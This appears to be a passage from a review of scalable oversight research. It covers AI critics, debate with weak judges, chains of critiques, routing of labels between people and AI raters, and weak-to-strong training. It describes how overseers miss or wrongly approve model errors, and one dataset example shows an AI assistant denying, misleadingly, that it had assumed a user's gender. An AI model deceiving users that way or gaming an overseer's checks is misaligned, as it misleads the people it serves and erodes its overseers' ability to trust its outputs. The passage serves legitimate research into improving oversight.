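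Neither set of bugs contains ordinary model errors that raters overlook, which are the errors a critic would have to catch to lower the error floor. The inserted bugs were harder to spot than natural ones, but people had made them, and a rater had already caught every one of the natural bugs.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called flawless. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

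The two percentages describe different sets of answers because the critic selected the first group. If it had objected to a quarter of all the answers, for example, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total. Assisted reviewers would then have found as many bad answers as unaided reviewers while reading only a quarter of the answers, which would save labour without catching more errors overall. The lower ratings also came from reviewers who had just read a critique, and a persuasive false objection could have misled some of them.

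CriticGPT raised many false alarms, some about bugs that did not exist and others about trivial points. It raised fewer than ChatGPT did, but many more than the contractors did. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating many candidate critiques and adding a bonus to each one's score for every passage it flagged. A larger bonus produces longer critiques that catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. They don't know which setting would produce the best training labels, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training.

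McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. These teams wrote much more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They raised false alarms less often than CriticGPT but more often than contractors alone. At the same number of false alarms, the teams found more problems than CriticGPT did alone, whatever setting it used. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out its mistakes. They would help less if they came to rely too heavily on the critic.

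### Five pairings of a strong model and a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, replaced the human judge with a model weaker than the one it judged. They used 976 competitive-programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. These checks supplied the gold labels, and the judge did not see their results.

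In each pairing, the stronger model wrote an answer and, under a separate prompt, acted as its critic. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, so it never had to argue for a position it considered false. In a debate, the judge read arguments from both sides. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge read only the answer and its author's defence of it. Elasky and colleagues also tested shorter versions, in which the judge saw the answer alone or with a single critique.

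They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For verdicts of "incorrect", the F1 score is 2c / (2c + w + m), where c is the number of wrong answers the judge rejected, w is the number of right answers it rejected, and m is the number of wrong answers it approved. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for verdicts of "correct". If 75% of the answers are right, a judge that approves them all is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

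The middle three columns below show the percentage of answers each party misjudged. The last column shows the gain in macro-F1 from using debate instead of consultancy, in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic | Judge with one critique | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 22% | 11% | 11% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
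| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24% | 9% | 9% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37% | 22% | 20% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 17% | 20% | 18% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 25% | 24% | 23% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the author's defence and come up with its own test, which sometimes led it to invent faults in correct programs. A simpler prompt raised the judge's score under consultancy by eight points and hardly changed its score under debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure. With that figure, the gains across the three pairings range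 from about 7 to 16 points. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains may shrink too.

Giving the judge more text to read does not explain the improvement, at least on code. Reading the work of two independent consultants instead of one did not measurably change the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1, and it lowered the smaller Qwen judge's by 5.6 points.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

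Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows that the critic was much better in the three successful pairings and little or no better in the other two. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

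Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting or summarising them. Elasky and colleagues had a model read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three successful pairings, judges checked at least 97% of the time when they had one critique. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% of the time when it saw only the answer, but 16% of the time when it also saw a critique. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. No person verified the model's classifications, but classification errors seem unlikely to explain drops this large.

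In one gpt-oss case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge responded with a table of test results that showed the program handling zero as a special case. The program had no such special case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence. In a Qwen case where the critique helped, the task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The program accepted some impossible sums. Without a critique, the judge retraced the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic argued that the program's lower limit on the sum was too low, the judge worked out the true minimum, tested a new input and rejected the program.

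The experiment can't show that both conditions are necessary, because the same two pairings failed both. The first condition alone would explain the results. A judge that copied the gpt-oss critic would have been wrong 20% of the time, compared with 17% when it judged alone. The first condition may also be too strict. A critic that is less accurate overall could still help a careful judge if it found flaws the judge had missed but could verify. The experiment didn't test such a pairing.

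In the successful pairings, the judge with one critique was about as accurate as the critic, so a developer could have skipped the judge and used the critic's verdict as the label with nearly the same result. A judge that checks claims is more useful when the critic may be unreliable or has learned to win arguments, for example because developers trained it against the judge. The critics in this experiment had no such training.

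### What one critique changes

A single critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the first critique gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of the questions. Excluding the original answer, the single-critique version cost about $0.76 per puzzle with the Opus models, compared with $1.55 for a full debate.

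Compared with consultancy, debate mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers. In the successful pairings, these approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections barely changed. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake. However, a critic that misses a flaw can make a judge more confident in a bad answer. Opus 4.5, judging alone, wrongly rejected 21% of all answers and wrongly approved 16%. With a critique, wrongful rejections fell to 1%, but wrongful approvals rose to 19%.

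False objections were rarer than missed flaws, and their rate varied by task. Critics wrongly objected to 1% or 2% of puzzle answers and to 3% to 11% of programs. A false claim about a puzzle has to fit several worked examples, but a mistaken trace of a program can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run it. One critic skipped a step in a correct program, concluded that it printed −1 instead of 3, and repeated the trace after the author pointed out the missing step.

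Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis. Both unsuccessful pairings involved code and comparatively weak judges, so the size of the critic's advantage is hard to separate from general ability. Like McAleese and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the improved labels, so any benefit to a student remains an assumption. They also left open whether critiques help with tasks such as designing experiments, where no test can supply the gold label.

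### Whether critiques of critiques are easier still

If checking a critique is easier than checking an answer, checking a critique of a critique might be easier still. People could then supervise very capable systems by judging only the last critique in a chain. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions per subject from Chinese examinations. A first-level critic read two people's answers to a question, explained which reasoning was sound and gave a final answer. A second-level critic did the same after reading those two answers and two first-level critiques.

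Accuracy rose at each level, but a second-level critique draws on five people's work. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues also took majority votes among five first answers and, separately, among three first-level critiques, which they count as equal effort. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the result of the better vote.

| Examination | First answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best equal-effort vote |
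|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

One question is worth about 1.6 points, so the second level beat the best vote by one question or less in every subject except mathematics. A third level, which Wen and colleagues tested in two subjects, beat the best equal-effort vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, a difference of two or three questions. Participants became faster in most subjects. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for a first answer to 10.3 for a second-level critique. But people at higher levels start with several worked answers, so faster and more accurate work doesn't show that judging a critique is inherently easier.

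The evidence is weaker for people judging chains of critiques written by an AI system, which is where the method would be most useful. Wen and colleagues tested two Qwen models on mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the participants did. Reading the model's answers raised human accuracy considerably, from 34% to 67% in one case. But at the third level, accuracy fell by one to three questions in three of the four settings. In the fourth, it fell at the second level and then recovered.

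Models judging their own chains of critiques did worse. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to choose between one right and one wrong input, it was right 56% of the time at the first and second levels and 52% at the third. When both inputs were wrong, it almost never found the right answer. These were small models from 2024, and current ones may do better. For now, there is good evidence for the first critique and a little for the second. Beyond that, a developer would need to show that each additional level works better than putting the same effort into more votes.

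### A checklist for using a critic

1. On the gold-labelled sample, score the critic's own verdicts as well as the judge's, and count wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately.
2. Check the gold labels themselves. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on a programming benchmark, debate appeared to raise wrongful approvals from 30% to 90%. They traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and a later automated review flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's tasks.
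3. Have experts plant flaws in some answers and record them, and leave some correct answers unchanged. The planted flaws show what the critic misses, and the unchanged answers show how often it raises false alarms.
4. Require each objection to include something the judge can test, such as a failing input, a contradictory passage or the exact step that is wrong.
5. Let the critic agree with a good answer, and let the judge reject both sides. A critic that must always object will invent flaws.
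6. Have the judge record the check it performed, and read a sample of these records. Where a program can settle the dispute, run it.
7. Adjust the number of objections to the cost of mistakes. More objections suit a judge who can dismiss false ones quickly.
8. Start with one critique, and add rebuttals or further levels only if they improve labels on the sample.
9. Repeat the measurements after changing the model, the judge's instructions or the type of task. In the larger Qwen pairing, a change of instructions alone halved the measured benefit.

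### Use by laboratories

There is little public evidence that laboratories use these methods in production. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is "no documented case" of leading AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. They make this remark in passing, while proposing a way to test whether researchers understand AI-written work. Laboratories may also use such methods without disclosing it.

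CriticGPT comes close to a documented case of model critiques improving the labels used to train a released model. McAleese and colleagues took almost all their examples from data that OpenAI collected to train its models, employed contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, and found errors in ChatGPT's training data. But their paper describes these as research experiments and does not report that OpenAI trained a released model on the corrected labels.

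Laboratories use AI reviewers on their own software. Bodkin and colleagues cite a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny writes that Anthropic is at a stage where automatic reviews help guard against faults in AI-written code and people intervene only in exceptional cases. Such a review can stop a bug from reaching a product, but it produces a training label only if developers use its verdict in training.

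## Dividing rating work between people and models

A developer who wants people to step in only for exceptional cases can have an AI rater label every item, then send people the ones it labels with low confidence. This is called routing. Unlike a critique, which helps a person rate an item, routing determines whether a person rates it. Routing is a form of hybridisation, which means combining ratings that people and models made separately. A later section covers another form, averaging the two ratings.

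### Routing by confidence

1. **Estimate confidence.** The developer asks the AI rater how sure it is, or has it rate the same item many times and counts how often the verdicts agree.
2. **Calibrate it.** Suppose that, on a sample with gold labels, the AI rater is right on only 70% of the items where it reports 90% confidence. The developer then treats a reported 90% as 70%.
3. **Set a threshold.** The developer tries different cut-off values on gold-labelled items and keeps the one that gives the most correct labels when people rate everything below it.
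4. **Route new items.** The AI rater's label stands above the threshold, and people rate the rest.

Calibration and threshold-setting should use different items from the final test. When a hundred thresholds are tried on the same items, the best score is partly due to luck, so it will be too high. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used 40% of their items for fitting and reported results on the other 60% in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They calibrated with isotonic regression, which converts each raw confidence into an estimated accuracy and requires only that a higher confidence never gets a lower estimate.

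The best threshold is the confidence at which the AI rater becomes as accurate as people on the same items, because any other threshold gives some items to the less accurate rater. The developer therefore has to know how accurate people are on the difficult items. If the AI rater is 55% sure of an answer but people are right on only 40% of such items, the item should stay with the AI.

### The fact-checking result, by arithmetic

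Jain and colleagues tested an AI fact-checker, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of the task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and about 33 attempts remained on average after badly formatted ones were removed. The majority verdict became the label, and the share of attempts that agreed with it became the confidence, which tracked accuracy fairly well.

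Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 0.62, which sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. Over the full set, the AI's 87.7% accuracy beat the human majority vote's 80.6%, but on those 280 the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. The accuracy of the combined labels follows from these figures:

- The AI was right on about 1,682 sentences in all, including 169 of the 280. It was therefore right on about 1,513 of the 1,638 sentences above the threshold, or 92.4%.
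- People were right on about 200 of the 280.
- Together that makes 1,713 correct labels out of 1,918, or 89.3%.

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the labels by 1.6 percentage points because they rated only the 15% of sentences where they were more accurate.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so 89.3% may be slightly too high. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so a lucky choice of threshold is less likely to explain the whole gain.

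Three people with special training in fact-checking rated each sentence, and the majority rating became the gold label. Any misconception they shared with the ordinary raters would have biased the scoring against the AI. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the gold labels and found them very accurate, so the effect was probably small.

Of the 205 errors left after routing, people made about 80. The AI made about 125, all in labels above the confidence threshold. Even if people had rated all 280 of their sentences correctly, accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%. The AI's confident errors go into the training data without anyone reviewing them. To find them, a developer also needs people to check a random sample of the confident labels.

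In other settings, a model's confident labels may be too unreliable to keep. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested Jev, a cheap model for labelling text. To pass, labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 had to be right at least 85% of the time and cover at least 15% of the items on the median task. Jev's confident labels weren't accurate enough to keep unconditionally, but its confidence still helped to rank items on most tasks.

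### Evidence without a verdict

The AI rater is the obvious source of help for people rating the difficult items, but it has just done badly on those items. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using separate groups of raters. Individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. Raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, were right on 73.3%. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

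The other forms failed largely because of over-reliance, meaning that raters followed the AI when it was wrong. Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for raters without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. With evidence alone, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

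Two further attempts to prevent over-reliance had little success. Some raters saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. They didn't over-rely on either, but they were no more accurate than raters without help, perhaps because they ignored the long text. Jain and colleagues offered other raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still followed the AI when it was wrong.

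To combine evidence with majority voting, Jain and colleagues ran another round with more ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and this raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 89.3% to 91.3%. But that round was open to people who had already practised the task, so evidence may not explain the whole increase.

A later round suggests that practice mattered. Individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Routing to a vote among these more experienced raters gave about the same accuracy without help (90.3%) as with evidence (90.5%). Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered it to 88.9%. The earlier comparison between separate groups therefore suggests mainly that quotations help inexperienced raters, and a developer should test the help again as raters improve.

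### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

Routing can only help when people and the AI make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity, Ω, as the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and the risk, R, as the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right.

A perfect router would always pick a correct answer when either side had one. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the items that only people get right, or equally the people's accuracy plus the items that only the AI gets right:

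P(perfect router correct) = P(AI correct) + Ω = P(people correct) + R.

A perfect router should be compared with the better of the two sources, because a developer could use that source for everything. Its gain is Ω if the AI is better and R if people are better. The equation also shows that the AI's lead over people equals R − Ω, so the AI is better exactly when Ω is smaller than R. The gain of a perfect router is therefore min(Ω, R).

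Shi and colleagues measured these quantities on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included answering factual questions, deciding whether an AI assistant had been deceptive, and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction. They recruited 416 raters and took the most common answer among three people for each item. The AI in the main comparison was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

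| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect router would reach 78.0% accuracy, 12.7 points better than the AI alone. A real router's gain is only the share of labels it corrects minus the share it makes wrong. If it sent a random half of the items to people, it would correct 6.35% of the labels and make 7.75% wrong, leaving accuracy 1.4 points lower than the AI's alone.

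If people and the AI made independent errors, people would be right on 62.5% of the items that the AI got wrong, and the opportunity would rise to 21.7%. People were actually right on only 36.7% of those items, so they and the AI tended to fail on the same items. These figures give an error consistency of about 0.39.

Sonnet tended to be right on the same items as a second AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, more than on the same items as people. On the held-out items, the correlation between Sonnet being right and Gemini being right was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Choosing whichever was right on each item would have given 74.9% accuracy with the two models and 79.1% with people and Sonnet. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

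### Why real routers captured so little

Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence signal, a calibration method and a pairing of people with a model. On average, routing items between people and the model scored 0.3 points below the better of the two alone, even though the test favored routing by counting only the rule that did best on the test items in each configuration. Routing still helped in some cases. Across all the held-out items, routing between Sonnet and people working without help scored about 0.9 points higher than Sonnet alone.

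Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence can identify errors. An AI rater that reports 65% confidence on every item and is right on 65% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use its confidence to choose between items. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The figure was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence and 68% for Gemini's. On the three deception datasets that Xu and colleagues used, it was about 50%.

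People also aren't always more accurate than a model when its confidence is low. Shi and colleagues looked at items where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. Where people and Sonnet disagreed on these items, people were right on 33 cultural knowledge questions and Sonnet on 17, but on a set of reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right on 17 and people on 11. Sending all uncertain items to people would therefore improve accuracy on the cultural questions but reduce it on the puzzles.

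Many of the errors that people could have corrected were confident ones. On unsafe instructions to the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people got right, so a router based on agreement kept all of them. Shi and colleagues also tried routers that read only the question and decided whether people or the model were likely to answer it better. On three datasets about safety and deception, these routers and the agreement-based one all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% on the other five datasets.

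A router with a weak signal may choose the same side every time. Shi and colleagues fitted a router for Gemini that always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 human corrections available on the test items. This is equivalent to not routing at all, though it is a reasonable policy when a router can't distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

### Help that removes corrections

Giving raters AI help can reduce the potential gain from routing work between them and a model. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage raters from just accepting the model's top answer. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it had high confidence in and left the rest to the rater.

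| | No help | Candidate answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

The smaller questions made people more accurate overall but much worse at correcting the AI. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have counted this as a success. With the candidate answers, the share of items that raters got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so a perfect router between Sonnet and the assisted raters would have reached only 72.4% accuracy, instead of 78.0%.

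For example, an AI assistant assumed a user was male when answering a question about their risk of eating disorders. When the user asked about this, the assistant replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The gold label was "deceptive", and all three raters without help agreed. Raters with help saw one reason to call the reply truthful and one to call it deceptive, and two of the three chose "truthful". Across that dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time.

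Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign raters to the different kinds of help, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change. But Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people a model's two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

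### What could explain the different results

The table below compares the three studies on the items they used to score routing. In the two rows for Shi and colleagues, Sonnet is the AI, the raters had no help, and the routing result comes from the best of three rules. FACTS is the closest of the eight datasets to Jain and colleagues' task because it consists of factual questions that a person or model can answer by searching the web.

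| Study | Items | People | AI | Routed | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, all datasets | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |
| Shi and colleagues, FACTS only | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 91.2% |

Much of the difference seems to come from the variety of tasks. On FACTS, routing gained 5 points over Sonnet, more than Jain and colleagues reported for routing without help, but almost nothing over Gemini, which was already right on 89.2% of the questions. The smaller overall gain includes deception and reasoning tasks on which confidence was a poor guide. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were also 19 points less accurate than the AI. That study's gain of 0.4 points is about four items, too few to distinguish from chance.

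Calibration probably contributed too. Jain and colleagues used about 33 verdicts per sentence from a model trained for a single task, and they set one threshold for that task. Shi and colleagues mostly had five answers per item, and they set each threshold on a mixture of tasks. After calibration on such a mixture, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 percentage points over the whole mixture but 14 to 18 points within a single dataset. A confidence of 70% therefore corresponded to different accuracies on different tasks, so a shared threshold could not suit them all.

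Search tools may explain why help worked in one study and made raters less accurate in the other. Jain and colleagues' helper gave raters quotations from web pages, which the raters could check. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the models that answered the FACTS questions could search the web, but the models that helped the raters could not. On those questions, candidate answers from a model without search lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points. The study is therefore not evidence against showing people retrieved material without a verdict.

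These explanations are tentative because no experiment varied one factor while holding the others fixed. The three studies also share an author, Rishub Jain, so they aren't independent replications. They measured label accuracy but didn't train a student model on the labels, so the effect of routing on a trained model is still unknown.

A developer can easily check whether routing is worth trying by counting the opportunity and the risk for each type of task in the gold-labelled sample, which already contains ratings from people and from the AI. If the smaller of the two is 2%, no router can gain more than two percentage points, and the money would be better spent on improving the raters. If it is 13%, the developer should next test whether confidence or another signal can identify the items that people would correct. The human ratings used for this count should come from people who haven't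 seen the AI's answer. Before adopting any form of help, the developer should repeat the count with that help in place.

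## Learning from a weaker supervisor without copying its errors

Even after careful routing, some labels in a training set are wrong, and the developer doesn't know which. A student model trained on them may reproduce these errors, or it may learn the task from the correct labels and become more accurate than its supervisor. Weak-to-strong training aims for the second outcome, using a student that is more capable than the person or model labelling its data.

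### A small model labels, a large one learns

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model, so that they could run many experiments without collecting new human labels. They worked at OpenAI with versions of GPT-4 of very different sizes. They trained a small model on gold labels for one part of a dataset and had it label another part. A large model then learned from those labels, and a second copy of the large model learned from gold labels to set the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) locates the student between the supervisor and the ceiling:

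PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In an experiment on photographs, an old image classifier, AlexNet, labelled 56.6% of the test images correctly. A student built on a newer model reached 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after learning from gold labels. It recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with gold labels, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 42%. A less capable student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with gold labels, for a PGR of about 58%. A student with a higher PGR can be less accurate because PGR compares each student with its own accuracy on gold labels.

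Most experiments used 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, and the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. But they also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires gold labels.

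### Letting the student overrule a label

Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answer:

loss = (1 − a) · CE(prediction, weak label) + a · CE(prediction, hardened prediction).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a predicted probability that differs from its target. The hardened prediction is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and a is its weight. Training with the two terms is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − a) · weak label + a · hardened prediction.

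Suppose the task is to judge whether "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" is true. The weak supervisor assigns this a probability of 0.3, and the student assigns it 0.8. Ordinary training would pull the student's probability down towards 0.3. If a is 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly instead.

Once a reaches 0.5, the target is never closer to the label than to the student's hardened answer. The labels matter mainly at the start, because Burns and colleagues raised a gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. In the example, the target stays below 0.5 until a passes about 0.29. Early training can teach the student which question it should answer, and later training lets it keep its own answers. But if the statement had been false, the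 same arithmetic would have strengthened the student's mistake, as with any signal based on the learner's own confidence.

The rounding also needs a rule that stops the student from giving the same answer to everything. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. A developer with unbalanced data would have to estimate the right share of "yes" answers. The rule is also practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

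The confidence loss helped most when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, raising the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also made little difference or lowered accuracy on some datasets, including some where larger models did worse even with gold labels.

### Chess and reward models

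On chess puzzles, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered almost none of the gap when the supervisor was very small, and larger students recovered less than smaller ones. Some students did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. Burns and colleagues recovered considerably more of the gap by having each student label puzzles for a slightly larger one. The same method helped only a little on the language tasks.

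Reward modelling produced the weakest results. The student predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, and it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Chains of models did not help. Training the student first to predict the text of the conversations, without any preference labels, raised that share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best point, chosen with gold labels, brought it to 30% or 40%.

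These results are discouraging because RLHF depends on a reward model. They also come from a fairly easy version of the problem. The gold labels were ordinary human preferences, so even a PGR of 100% would still have reproduced the raters' preferences. Burns and colleagues also didn't train a language model to maximise the students' scores, so they didn't test whether those scores could withstand reward hacking.

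### Which errors the student inherits

A student can beat its supervisor because some of the supervisor's errors don't fit any rule the student can learn. For example, a teacher might mark essays 2 points too high in the morning and 2 points too low in the afternoon, and also give long essays 1 point too many and short essays 1 point too few. If the teacher marks half the essays of each length in the morning, the errors are +3, +1, −1 and −3 equally often, and the mean squared error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5.

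A student model that is given the essays but not the time of marking cannot represent the morning error. With enough essays, it learns the average mark for each kind of essay, and the morning and afternoon errors cancel. It can represent the length error, so it learns that error in full, which leaves the student with a mean squared error of 1.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, express the improvement in terms of misfit, the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels it learned from. In its simplest form, the result is

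student's error = supervisor's error − misfit.

In the example, the student's marks differ from the teacher's by 2 points on every essay, so the misfit is 4 and the student's error is 5 − 4 = 1. The identity is Pythagoras's theorem applied to functions. The best fit to the labels is the nearest point in the set of functions the student can represent, and the line from the labels to that point meets the set at a right angle. If the student's input included the time but not the length, the misfit would be 1 and the error would be 4. If the input included both, the student would copy the teacher exactly.

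The result requires numerical targets, squared error and a student that finds the best fit. The set of functions available to the student must also contain the true function and be convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. For convex sets in general, the equation becomes an inequality, and the student improves by at least the misfit. Training only a network's final layer satisfies the convexity condition, but retraining the whole network usually doesn't. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy. For sets that aren't convex, they obtained a similar result for mixtures of k strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

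A developer needs some gold labels to find out whether a student has improved. Misfit, the student's disagreement with its training labels, can be measured without gold labels, but a student may disagree either because it has corrected errors in its labels or because it cannot represent the truth. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) constructed two cases with identical labels and identical student predictions. The misfit is 1 in both, but training raises the squared error by 1 in one case and lowers it by 3 in the other. The cases differ only in the truth, so even unlimited unlabelled data cannot distinguish them.

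In an experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues also found that the student inherited errors it could reproduce and filtered out random ones. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, it barely improved on them. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the reproducible ones, the student removed roughly just the random errors.

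### Keeping the labels that are probably right

Another way to avoid inheriting errors is to leave out labels that are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels their supervisors were most confident in, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether its answer was correct. They then used the network to score the supervisor's labels on new questions and trained the student on the highest-scoring ones.

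The table gives accuracy in percent. Each training method used the same number of examples.

| Task, supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student before training | Unselected weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B → 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
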